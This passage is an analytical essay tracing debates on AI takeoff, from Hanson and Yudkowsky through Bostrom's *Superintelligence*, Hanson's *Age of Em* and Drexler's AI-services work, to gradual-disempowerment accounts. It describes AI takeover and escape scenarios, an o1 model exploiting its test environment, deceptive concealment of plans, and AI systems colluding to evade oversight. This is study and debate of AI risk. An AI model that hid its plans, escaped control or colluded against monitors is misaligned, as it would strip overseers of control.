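Hanson described his own forecast in "Emulations Go Foom", in which several groups race to emulate a brain. Once a copy costs less to run than workers in some profession earn, somebody starts selling copies because the revenue is irresistible. Regulators and customers take months or years to accept them, and competitors catch up in the meantime. The first seller might make trillions, and a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But Hanson couldn't see how anyone would get far enough ahead to take over, unless there was a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

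Shulman replied that copying people is an easy way to make a cartel. He imagined a government that controls a large share of the world's computers and develops emulation in secret:

1. It scans a few people, chosen for intelligence, skill and loyalty.
2. It tests the copies' loyalty exhaustively. It can test some of them to destruction, since it has others.
3. It runs enormous numbers of copies at high speed, and sets them to work on making emulation cheaper, so that it can run even more.
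4. It regularly replaces the copies with earlier saved versions, which also check whether any change has altered the copies' values.
5. The copies run its military robots, watch its population, and extend its control to the rest of the planet.

The result is a singleton with the project's values. Creating it requires only Hanson's technology, not an AI that rewrites itself. Shulman also thought that social democrats or libertarians might attempt this with good intentions, because they would expect a worse outcome if they left the chance to somebody else.

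Hanson had acknowledged in 1994 that some families of copies might be very loyal, but he doubted that they could support a strong cartel. He argued that companies would choose people who stayed sane as emulations and earned high wages, and that few of those would be fanatics. He added that identical twins fight, ideologues split into factions, and learning to alter human nature would take time. Shulman answered that saved versions would keep copies loyal without changing human nature, and that no president who understood the technology would leave it to a private company. Hanson said the comments read like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them remotely plausible. James Miller, an economist who was also contributing guest posts, replied that he did.

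A calmer disagreement concerned how a lead would grow. Shulman described it with three quantities: s, the knowledge of how to make emulations, measured in researcher-years spent so far; h, the project's amount of hardware; and e, the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge grows at a rate of h × e, and e rises as knowledge accumulates. Suppose e is proportional to s and knowledge doubles once a year. With ten times as much hardware, knowledge would double about every five weeks. A government that handed over its server farms could therefore turn steady progress into an explosion. If each advance is much harder than the last, e rises more slowly and the explosion dies down, even with the extra hardware.

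Yudkowsky added that the leader would get its researchers at cost while others paid the market price. Hanson replied that this ignored opportunity cost. Suppose a copy costs $10,000 a year to run and could earn $100,000 working for someone else. A company that keeps the copy for its own research gives up the $100,000, so the research costs it that much. If companies gained much by buying from themselves, big conglomerates would beat smaller firms, and usually they don't. Miller pointed out that a company in second place could also borrow whatever it needed, if investors expected it to catch up.

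Hanson was right about the cost, but Shulman had an independent reason to keep the copies in-house. Selling them might reveal how to make them, and a few more months of private research could be worth more than any rent. He added that lenders might not fund anyone in such a race, because they couldn't force a winner who had taken over the world to repay them.

In "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", Shulman raised what looks like the hardest problem for Hanson's economy. In his example, millions of copies of a programmer called Alice live on one company's computers. A new programming language makes them obsolete, and copies of Bob, who has learned it, will work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, so the company is about to switch them off. If they resist, with help from others who expect the same fate, the owners of capital, including the human investors whom Hanson expected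 to get rich, could lose everything. If some method reliably prevents them from resisting, a government could use it to build an army of obedient copies and take over.

Hanson denied that the choice was so stark. In "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap", he argued that ordinary people in poor societies had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the old without living under totalitarian rule. He suggested several ways to prevent revolts, such as using devices to disable bodies due for repossession, staggering replacements, and training only minds that hadn't rebelled in simulated tests. Owners might also promise retired copies a slow, cheap virtual life. He compared these methods to repossessing cars and checking job applicants for a peaceful work history, which nobody thinks lead to world dictatorship.

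But Hanson's own reasoning supports Shulman's view here. Hanson wrote that societies which avoided costly promises to retired copies, and had few revolts, would have a substantial competitive advantage. If so, businesses would have a reason to select for copies that accept being switched off. Shulman developed this idea in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). A copy that cares more about its group than about its own survival is cheaper to use, because the group can delete it when it is tired or out of date and restart from a saved version. Competition would therefore favour what he called superorganisms, groups whose members will sacrifice themselves for the whole. He thought superorganisms might override human values, but might also be good at solving problems that need global cooperation.

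A superorganism would act much like a single agent, but there could be many evenly matched superorganisms, which would still leave a world of many actors, though fewer and larger ones. A singleton would emerge only if one superorganism gained a lead that the rest couldn't close, so Shulman's argument depends on leaks and growth rates as much as Yudkowsky's does. But it removes one of Hanson's main reasons for expecting safety, that any large workforce will be too quarrelsome to conspire.

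Hanson gave a more general answer in "Total Tech Wars". Every new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a race or a war. If each side believes the other wants total victory, each will fight for it. Hanson therefore thought that careless talk about a winner who takes everything was itself dangerous. Shulman had already said that he would prefer treaties backed by inspection to a race. In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky argued that a single power at the top isn't bad in itself and that what matters is what it does. He had said earlier in the debate that a mind stronger than all others could be quite friendly if it neither killed people nor ordered them about. By this stage Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what sort of future to want, which studies of growth rates couldn't resolve.

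### The vote and the search for numbers

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson put "won" in quotation marks and remarked that contrarians usually win such debates. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, and a commenter who had heard the recording said that more of the audience was undecided. The debate seems to have made the audience less sure without persuading many people of either view.

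The following spring Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the institute, asked the researcher Kaj Sotala to write a summary, as LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records. The summary takes up 56 pages of the e-book. Haggstrom called it competent and fair but thought it added very little. He recommended the book's last chapter much more warmly.

That chapter is *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), in which Yudkowsky tries to turn his side of the debate into a research problem. The main question is how much further improvement a mind gets when it invests its improvements in becoming better still. He goes back to Fermi's reactor and describes three possibilities:

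| | Value of k | Why | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | Below 1 | Each further gain takes exponentially more computing | AIs cost more than they are worth, and life goes on much as before |
| Combustion | Slightly above 1 | Any one AI is a tiny part of the world's research | The whole economy gradually speeds up |
| Explosion | Well above 1 | An AI can improve its own software and buy or steal more hardware | One AI rapidly leaves everyone behind |

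Yudkowsky attributes roughly the second view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. For the third, he argues from evolution. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to have become exponentially harder to find. (He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified.)

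The reactor also shows why delays matter. About 0.6 per cent of its neutrons came out late, and the reaction needed them to keep going, so its output doubled only every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. A self-improving AI might likewise improve slowly if it had to wait for new chip factories, and very fast if it could find enough improvements in its own code.

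Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its growth curves precisely enough that some could be ruled out using historical evidence. This was partly a concession to Hanson, who had asked for a connection to data from the start. But even a good estimate of k wouldn't settle their dispute. Yudkowsky asks whether one AI "or a global population of AIs" could pass the threshold, and if it takes the whole population, returns could be explosive without any project ever getting far ahead. Settling the dispute would also require knowing how much of its own progress a leading project makes, and how soon its rivals can copy the rest.

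Neither man's forecast could easily be tested before the event. Yudkowsky expected little to happen below the threshold, so years of ordinary progress wouldn't count against him. Hanson based his forecast on so few past growth modes that he gave a quarter to a half chance that the pattern would break down, and said he would be only mildly surprised if it did. They could have agreed to track earlier signs, such as the lead between the best project and the second best, or the share of improvements that come from a few big ideas. The list of factors in Hanson's post would have been a good starting point, but they never agreed which results would support whose forecast.

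Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what later evidence showed, as they had about EURISKO. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and soon beat the versions that had studied them. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that a fairly simple design could overtake much accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that success at one game with fixed rules was little evidence of how many separate tools a general intelligence would need.

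## Bostrom's Superintelligence and Hanson's Age of Em, 2014–2016

In *Superintelligence* (2014), published a year after the debate came out as an e-book, Bostrom stated the single-agent account most fully and included most of the rival ideas. The book opens with Hanson's growth modes and the two-week doubling time that another jump might bring, then says that its own argument doesn't need them. Bostrom also drops the word "singularity", which Vinge and Kurzweil had popularised, because it had acquired too many meanings and a techno-utopian flavour.

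### Where the older ideas went

Bostrom considered five paths to superintelligence: AI, brain emulation, improved biological brains, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. He gave about four pages to the merger of humans and machines, which is central to Kurzweil's picture. Bostrom thought brain–computer links would require many inventions and tests, and therefore the backing of an industry or a national programme, whereas a small group or even one person might take the last step to AI.

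Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excluded companies and the scientific community, but *Superintelligence* includes "collective superintelligence", a large number of lesser minds working together. The other two forms it describes are faster minds and better ones. Bostrom argued that any of the three could eventually develop whatever abilities it lacked, but he allowed that a collective might be superhuman at producing wealth and still be poor at strategy. Miller and Drexler's software market would look roughly like this, and such a system might never try to take control of anything.

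In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI uses Drexler's nanotechnology. In one version, the AI improves itself, hides its plans, and spreads microscopic replicators around the world too thinly for anyone to detect. At a set time, the replicators produce nerve gas or mosquito-like robots everywhere at once. In another version, the AI ignores people and covers the planet with solar panels and computers. Bostrom offered these as illustrations, since a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan.

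Bostrom also considered Drexler's idea of a machine that is brilliant at engineering and little else. He thought it conceivable but suspected that it would need a much broader mind to interpret its users' requests, predict how a design would behave in the real world, and obtain materials. He had a similar doubt about "tool" AI, meaning software not designed to pursue goals. To be as useful as an agent, it might need very powerful internal search, which might produce plans that nobody intended.

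Moravec had imagined minds spreading through space and evolving as they competed. Bostrom's AI would spread through self-copying probes that proofread their software several times and correct any errors, so its goals would stay the same even in distant galaxies. The AI would also have no rivals by this stage of Bostrom's scenario, so there would be none of the competition that Moravec's evolving society needs.

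### From a lead to control

Bostrom calls a lead big enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Whether the first project gets one depends largely on how long takeoff lasts compared with the usual gap between rivals. To estimate that gap, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, including the fission bomb, satellites and long-range missiles. The slower side lagged by 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before any other project starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

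For speeds in between, much depends on whether progress accelerates. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the "crossover point", after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. A rival starts six months later. The leader finishes in month 12, but the rival doesn't reach the crossover point until month 15. Bostrom thinks the leader could use the three months in between to disable the rival permanently.

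Hanson had argued that discoveries leak to competitors. Bostrom agreed that imitation helps followers, but compared them to racing cyclists, who lose the shelter of the rider in front if they drop too far back. A project that is too far behind might steal the leader's latest methods but be unable to run them. A competitor also can't hire away parts of an AI as it could a company's underpaid engineers, because those parts need not have ambitions of their own.

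A project with such a lead might still decline to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both favoured launching or threatening a first strike to preserve that monopoly. The government instead proposed international control of nuclear technology, but Stalin refused. Bostrom gives several reasons people hold back. Few states would stake all their territory on a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion. Conspirators also have to fear one another, because if sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same. These restraints might not apply to a single AI, and with enough technical superiority, conquest would take very few of its resources.

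The nuclear example also counts against Bostrom. The United States had a four-year monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history and did not form a singleton, so a lead of months is weak evidence by itself that an AI would. The argument works only if the AI wants control much more than the United States did, or has an advantage much larger than a few early bombs.

Katja Grace (2014) raised another objection in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group that autumn. Before the crossover point, she pointed out, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving about as fast as the project. In Bostrom's example, this period covers the first nine months, and a rival with access to the same outside work might not stay six months behind.

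Christiano was more concerned with the size of the team under discussion, which had a billion-dollar budget. He noted that a thousandfold rise in productivity would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces, and a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than to let it steal theirs. But he accepted that a very fast jump could be decisive, especially if it took everyone by surprise.

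Another participant, Joshua Fox, cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that European diseases had killed many of the defenders and that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. Several years later, Daniel Kokotajlo thought the rebels made the comparison better, since an AI could also recruit human factions and end up in power after the fighting. If so, an AI would not have to outproduce the world to win, but it would depend on people being divided enough to help it.

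### Hanson's economy and how it might end

Bostrom devotes 26 of the 260 pages of *Superintelligence* to a world with many superintelligent powers. He starts from Hanson's lightly regulated economy of cheap digital minds and compares human workers to horses. The US horse population fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s because tractors and cars took over their work. It later recovered to nearly 10 million because richer Americans could afford to ride for fun.

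Unlike horses, people own capital and can vote. Hanson had relied on capital to make ordinary investors rich, but Bostrom doubted that they would keep pace with the machines. A wealthy, skilled machine may invest its money better than a human who has to trust an adviser. The machines' share of the economy would then approach 100 per cent, although humans could still get richer in absolute terms. Humans could earn as much as machines only if somebody had completely solved what Bostrom calls the control problem (how to make a superintelligence do what its makers want). A loyal machine could then manage their savings, so Hanson's prediction for human investors depends on some of the same safety research that everyone else needs.

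For the digital workers, Bostrom's main uncertainty is whether they would enjoy their lives. Owners could adjust their moods and would choose whatever made them most productive. That might be joyful eagerness in a virtual palace, or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. (He also returns to his 2004 worry that competition might eliminate conscious minds altogether.)

Bostrom then argues that this world might not stay divided among many powers for long. One reason is that if emulations come first, they will do research at enormous speed, and some may bring about a second transition by building a self-improving AI. If two powers came through the first transition a few days apart, and research ran thousands of times faster than it does now, those few days could be enough for the leader to make the breakthrough and act on it. He notes that this advantage disappears if spying speeds up as much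 as research does. Deterrence would also be weaker, because digital people who lost nine-tenths of their number could restore them from backups.

Shulman's superorganisms are another possible cause, since perfectly loyal staff would let firms and states grow much larger without falling apart. The powers might also unite by treaty to avoid wars and races. Such a treaty would be hard to police, because an official could order her subordinates to cheat and to hide it even from her, erase her own memory of the order, and then pass a lie-detector test. An agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against great powers would itself be a singleton.

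A treaty that all the powers help design is a very different outcome from conquest by whoever makes the second breakthrough, and Hughes would have welcomed something like it. Bostrom gives no odds for either outcome and admits that the powers might instead fight indefinitely. He concludes that a world of many powers would not necessarily be attractive, then returns to "how we could safely keep a single superintelligent AI".

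Much of *Superintelligence* would still matter if there were a thousand equally matched AIs. Each would have whatever goals its designers managed to give it, so the chapters on motivation and on teaching human values to machines apply to all of them. But the preface's claim that "we will only get one chance" assumes that the first failed AI would be powerful enough to prevent a second attempt, which would require it to have a decisive lead or act together with other AIs.

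One of Bostrom's most useful arguments assumes competition. He describes a race in which each team decides how much safety work to do, and that work slows it down. If the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so in equilibrium they all take none. Adding teams increases the risk, and so does letting them see how their rivals are doing. The risk falls if skill matters more than haste, or if each team has a stake in the others' success.

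### Inside the age of em

Hanson published his book *The Age of Em* in 2016 ("em" is short for "emulation"). He had explained its method in a talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012). There he treats an emulated mind as a sealed box that people can run, copy or stop, but can't take apart or combine with another. He then applies standard economics to a world of such minds after the initial shock has passed. As in 1994, he assumes little regulation, to give a baseline for judging possible rules.

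The Age of Em repeats Hanson's basic result from 1994, that copying pushes wages down to about the cost of running a copy, and adds a great deal of social detail. Employers might choose a few hundred people out of seven billion and fill the world with trillions of copies of them. An em at a meeting might never have met a particular copy of George, but would know what Georges are like. Copies of the same person would form clans, which Hanson thought could handle their members' finances, legal liability and political representation.

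Ems could also run at different speeds, and Hanson expected the cost of running an em to rise roughly in proportion to its speed. Faster ems would need smaller bodies to feel natural, and would have to live closer together, because signals take time to travel.

| Speed compared with a human | Height of a matching body | Outside time in which the em lives a year | Farthest partner for a natural conversation |
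|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human height | 1 year | Anywhere on Earth |
| 16 | About 11 cm | 23 days | 1,000 km |
| 256 | About 7 mm | 34 hours | 60 km |
| 16 million | – | 2 seconds | 1 m |

The fastest ems would tend to be the bosses. In a firm of 341 people where every manager has four subordinates, the top three levels contain 21 managers, who spend much of their time in meetings with one another. A single em running 21 times faster could replace them all.

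Many copies would exist only for a short task. Hanson's example is a plumber who remembers an easy life of working two hours a day. Every morning a thousand copies of him each start a two-hour job. Afterwards 999 of them end, and the remaining one has the rest of the day off. About 99 per cent of the hours that he and his copies live through are therefore work. Ems who are no longer useful could retire and run at a thousandth of normal speed, for a thousandth of the cost.

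Hanson thought the em economy might double every year, month, week or even day. The era would last only a year or two of outside time, but typical ems would experience thousands of years of history. He compared humans living on their investments to today's pensioners, whom nobody kills for their money because killing them would threaten institutions that everyone else relies on. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since workers today have parents who are pensioners and expect to become pensioners themselves. Retired ems, who would also be slow and live on savings, might be allies for humans.

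### Would it last, and would it be good?

The best-known review, *Book Review: Age of Em*, was by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016), who loved the book but disagreed with much of it. Hanson had written that his analysis would usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his assumptions held, and at least 10 per cent without assuming that they did. As a precedent for long-range forecasting, he cited the engineer John Watkins, who in 1900 described life a century later. Alexander judged eight of Watkins's 28 predictions at least somewhat correct, which is also about 30 per cent, but many of the others were far off, such as the prediction that peas would be as large as beets.

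Alexander also questioned whether ems would come first. Hanson had informally asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, heard answers of 5 to 10 per cent, and concluded that human-level AI was centuries away. Surveys of AI researchers usually gave estimates of under fifty years. For emulation, Hanson accepted the optimism of a few futurists, even though scientists were then struggling to simulate a worm.

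The most damaging objection to the scenario is that ems wouldn't stay recognisably human. Alexander imagines a battery company that replaces its workers, its inventor and its chief executive with software because each change raises profits. Eventually its lenders and customers are software too, and it makes batteries for trucks that supply other companies like itself. The economy keeps growing with nobody left to enjoy it. He sees ems as an early stage of this. Hanson accepts that engineers would make small adjustments to em minds, such as reducing sexual desire. Alexander expects them to add permanent, precisely targeted stimulants and to give employers control of the brain's reward system. A worker altered like that wouldn't want leisure or fall in love.

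Hanson's book contains a partial answer. He expected little slavery, because the rule of law would be strong, free workers are more productive, and owners would gain little from enslaving people who already work for subsistence wages. But an employer who controls a worker's pleasure doesn't need to own the worker. Hanson's reasoning about selection also supports Alexander, since investors would copy whichever altered em produced the most. Treating the em's mind as a sealed box was a reasonable simplification for the first months. It's hard to believe that trillions of fast minds, with saved copies of themselves to experiment on, would leave it sealed for thousands of years of their own time.

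Kokotajlo, commenting on the review, asked what comes after the em era. If ems build a superhuman AI after two years, the fate of both humans and ems depends on who builds it and how careful they are. That step from ems to AI is Bostrom's second transition. Hanson said he was describing one era and had no forecast for the next, so his account doesn't compete with the single-agent account of how things end.

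Hanson pointed out in the em world's favor that ems would have no hunger or disease, and that most would descend from people who love to work. He added that farmers would have found our lives as shocking as we find the lives of ems. Alexander conceded that this argument is hard to answer if only happiness counts, but replied that *Brave New World* also has full employment and plenty to eat. He was willing to defend his own values even if they were provincial and arbitrary.

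Hanson wrote that a local intelligence explosion "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". Alexander thought this was unfair, because Hanson himself expected most of civilisation to pass from humans to ems within a year or two.

### What readers should do

Bostrom wanted talented people to work on the control problem before an intelligence explosion, and to put off philosophical questions that a superintelligence could answer later. Because even well-meant efforts might backfire, he prioritized strategic research and building a capable group of people who take the subject seriously. He also proposed that firms promise in advance to share any profits above some enormous level, say a trillion dollars a year, with all of humanity. The promise would cost them almost nothing when they made it and leave them less to fight over.

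Bostrom rejected an argument for speed that he found in Drexler's writing on nanotechnology. The argument was that people will prepare for a dangerous technology only once a large research effort is under way, and that an early effort will take longer to succeed, so research should start at once to allow more time to prepare. He distrusted plans that work by playing on other people's misconceptions.

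Hanson had wanted emulation sooner, while computers were still expensive. Bostrom saw some advantages in having it before AI. If the leading project were six months ahead and ran careful emulations at 100,000 times human speed, the emulations would have 50,000 years of their own time to work on the control problem. But humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. Research on emulation might also produce an AI that borrowed methods from the brain without inheriting human motives. Bostrom thought the plan was attractive mainly for someone very pessimistic about our ability to control AI directly.

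Hanson asked for less in *The Age of Em*. He advised readers who wanted to prevent the em era to begin by imagining it closely, as an em would experience it, and to listen to what ems would say about us. This is good advice for judging a foreign society, but an era that lasts two years would give humans very little chance to act on their conclusions once it had begun.

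## Many-actor accounts return to AI safety, 2019–2026

Drexler returned to superintelligence as a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Between December 2016 and November 2018 he shared a series of documents with AI safety researchers, mostly in response to their discussions, and the institute published them together in January 2019 as *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). The report argues that superhuman ability could come from a growing stock of AI services, systems that each do a bounded job, rather than from a single agent that pursues its own goals in the world. Together the services would cover everything people want done, including developing new services.

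### Ability without an agent

Drexler's clearest example is translation. A superhuman translator might know a great deal of psychology, history and geophysics, because all of it helps with difficult texts. But its task ends when it has produced the translation, so it needs no plans for the wider world. Drexler adds that pressure to perform makes such systems narrower. He expects well-optimised components to have "no spare time to daydream about world domination", since a translator that uses computing power on anything else costs more to run.

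This is convincing for translation, where anyone can tell when the job is done, but less so for a job like running a shipping company for ten years, where almost any extra knowledge or influence might prove useful.

He treats the intelligence explosion similarly. AI research consists of tasks, such as searching for better designs, tuning them and testing the results. If AI gradually learns to do whatever people do, it will take over these tasks too, and each task it speeds up will help automate the next. One system might propose designs while others train and test them, and the finished product, such as a translator, would contain none of the machinery that produced it. Progress could become extremely fast without any program rewriting itself.

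A world of many AI systems could still have very few people in charge, because one company might own nearly all the AI services. Drexler says that his model fits both strong and weak centralisation, and that accelerating progress could lead to the strong kind.

All this has much in common with the software market Drexler and Miller designed in 1988. The report thanks Miller, and its bibliography includes Moravec, Kurzweil and Hanson, but it doesn't cite Drexler and Miller's papers or *Engines of Creation*. Drexler says he made little effort to credit ideas, so missing citations are weak evidence that a later writer arrived at an idea independently.

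Drexler says Minsky urged him around 1990 to write up a way of getting trustworthy answers from superintelligent systems that nobody trusts, but he put it off for more than 25 years. The worry is that such systems would cover for one another. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints the argument, Drexler says collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that can talk freely and deal with each other repeatedly. Developers can make it harder by using many systems with different training and rival tasks, limited contact and no memory of earlier rounds.

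If each critic of a dangerous plan has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet, and one objection is enough to expose the plan, fifty independent critics would all keep quiet only about once in 200 times. As with Drexler's inspectors of 1986, the protection depends on the critics not sharing a blind spot, which is harder to ensure when a few companies supply most of the models.

### Why not build the agent?

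In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued, in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", that systems that only advise people will lose to systems that act. An adviser has to wait for somebody to approve each step, so an agent is faster. An agent can also become more capable by choosing what to learn from and which experiments to run. If this argument is right, somebody will build agents whatever safety researchers recommend.

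Drexler first replies that customers want the service, not the agent. Where speed matters, as in steering a car, a bounded system can act by itself. In strategy, quality matters more than speed, and a system able to make excellent decisions could just as well suggest excellent options. He also expects senior people to hold on to their authority.

Some customers may not want options, though. An investor might want a machine that makes money by any legal means without asking questions. Drexler calls money-maximisers a particularly difficult case. He also concedes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people will probably build such agents "unless actively prevented".

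Drexler's more important reply is therefore that if superhuman services come first, people can use them to study the control problem and build defences before any dangerous agent exists. Like his 1986 plan for active shields, this fails if the danger arrives before the defences are ready.

Language models made an early arrival more likely. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his 2023 review of his report, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one general technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this weakened his argument that a general agent would be much harder to build, and he now said that their development "seems likely". He was also uneasy that a language model without goals of its own can play the part of a system that has them, including one that plans to conquer the world.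 He still saw no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be worth more than an equally capable organisation of task-focused agents.

Drexler, who is now at the research organisation RAND Europe, has developed that alternative in his newsletter, AI Prospects. He calls it an agency architecture, in the sense of a government agency. If a city wants flood protection, for example, several AI systems compete to propose plans and find faults in each other's. People choose a plan, with AI advisers explaining the trade-offs. Specialised agents carry out the pieces within fixed budgets and deadlines, while other systems monitor them and report back. The plan also sets out how it can be changed, so nobody has to get one powerful machine to accept correction.

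Drexler's politics have changed more than his engineering. In 1986 he wanted the democracies to reach assemblers first and use their lead to stop everyone else from catching up. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he warns against betting on dominance, because nobody can be confident of winning an AI race or an eventual conflict between AI systems. He adds that abundance reduces the gain from winning. If two rivals each own half of an economy that AI could multiply a thousandfold, and value every doubling of their wealth equally, sharing the growth gives each of them about ten doublings. Seizing 90 per cent of the enlarged economy gives the winner less than one doubling more. If the loser kept only its present wealth, a rival would need a better than 92 per cent chance of winning to make the attempt worthwhile.

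This partly answers Hanson's complaint that people never stop wanting more, since the sum doesn't depend on their stopping. Drexler grants that it doesn't make anyone secure, because a rival with vast resources might still attack. He therefore also wants defences that work and ways for each side to verify what the other is doing.

Drexler says much less about who would want agents anyway. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists this among the questions he leaves underexplored, along with economic concentration and how a world with such abilities might go badly wrong.

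### What it takes to want something

By November 2025 Drexler was disputing the third step of the single-agent account. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he argues that every intelligence we have known came with a drive to survive because animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, whereas developers select AI models for how well they do tasks. In his view, a model can reason about self-preservation, or act it out, without being organised around it. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry uses Drexler's work to make the stronger claim that today's systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, and would sit idle forever if nobody asked them anything.

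That overstates the case, because developers train language models rather than writing out their goals as a program. Drexler is more careful. He accepts Omohundro's claim that a system which persistently pursued an unlimited goal would seek resources and resist interference. He denies only that a system must pursue such a goal in this way to be highly capable.

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, had argued in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023) that ability and wanting are harder to separate. He uses "wanting" in a purely behavioural sense. A system that can finish a long project has to keep returning to its target after unexpected obstacles, and that is most of what people mean when they say it wants the target. He agrees that language models show no steady preferences unless someone sets them up to. A commenter objected that one can plan the destruction of the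 world without wanting to destroy it. The reply was that a planner need not want that particular thing, but this doesn't show that it can plan without wanting anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares built this into the fullest recent statement of the single-agent account, their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Programmers would design the seed AI of 2001, but in the book companies grow an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, without understanding what they have made. They argue that training for success on hard problems produces want-like behaviour but gives developers little control over what the system wants. A superintelligence with odd wants, they argue, would have better uses for the Earth than keeping us alive, and would win any conflict. They illustrate this with a story about one AI, Sable, that escapes its makers and takes over, and they call for a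 worldwide halt.

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples shows where the disagreement lies. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the server had failed to start. The model found a weakness in the surrounding test system, used it to start the server, and made the server print the text. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as an early sign of AI that won't stop at obstacles. A defender of AI services can point out that the model used an odd method to complete a small task and then stopped. Both readings are plausible, and it would help to know whether training models to persist through longer and longer tasks eventually leads them to pursue goals beyond the task.

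### Losing control to nobody in particular

Suppose Drexler is right and no machine ever wants the world. People might still lose it. In March 2019, two months after Drexler's report, Christiano published a short post called "What Failure Looks Like", which begins by setting aside the picture of one malicious AI that takes everybody by surprise. He describes two ways to fail:

1. Machine learning is good at achieving what people can measure. It is easier to lower the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to make voters feel informed than to inform them. As these systems come to run more of society, the measured numbers keep improving while the things people cared about slip away, and manipulation makes it hard for them to notice.
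2. Some systems acquire a tendency to seek influence, because behaving well is a good way to get it. They do useful work until a war or some other shock causes many of them to fail at once, by which time society can't manage without them.

In the second route, many machines have the wrong goals, and none needs a lead over the others. Christiano thought a fast enough takeoff would look more like the picture he had set aside. He names none of the four futurists in the post, but he was familiar with the older debate. He had argued about takeovers in Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book, and Drexler thanks him in the 2019 report.

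Drexler also thanks Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, whose 2021 post "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" borrows from Christiano's title. In its main story, companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, then let it make them. The most automated companies deal fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Eventually they form a "production web" that can supply all its own needs and gradually uses up the farmland, water and air humans depend on. Regulators hesitate because the companies make so many useful things. Critch mainly argues that fixing any single AI would change very little, because if one company stopped, another would take its place.

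This resembles the battery company Alexander imagined in a review of Hanson, and the uninhabited economy Bostrom derived from Hanson's uploads in 2004. Critch replaced the uploads with ordinary firms that buy ordinary software, which makes the early steps more plausible, but the last steps are less plausible because people with votes, shares and armies would have to accept them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, tries to explain why those powers might fail. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. AI can do those things instead. A government that gets its revenue from automated firms and its security from machines has less reason to respond to citizens, and firms that sell mainly to other firms have less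 reason to respond to consumers. Each loss of influence makes the others harder to reverse, since wealth buys political influence and politics shapes what people accept. People could lose influence in this way even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about the state is nearly the same as Drexler's in *Engines of Creation*, where he feared governments that no longer needed their people. But it is closer to the work of Christiano and Critch, and they seem to have rediscovered Drexler's idea rather than taken it from him. Moravec saw the oil-rich Gulf states as a cheerful preview of life without work, while Kulveit and colleagues treat states that live on resource revenue as a warning about governments with little need to answer to taxpayers.

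The paper's argument is weakest about the period before people become unnecessary. People would still have most of their power then, and AI advisers able to explain what was coming, so they could insist on shares in the automated firms or a lasting say in government. The authors can answer, as Bostrom did in 2004, that a country which slowed down to protect its citizens would fall behind its neighbours.

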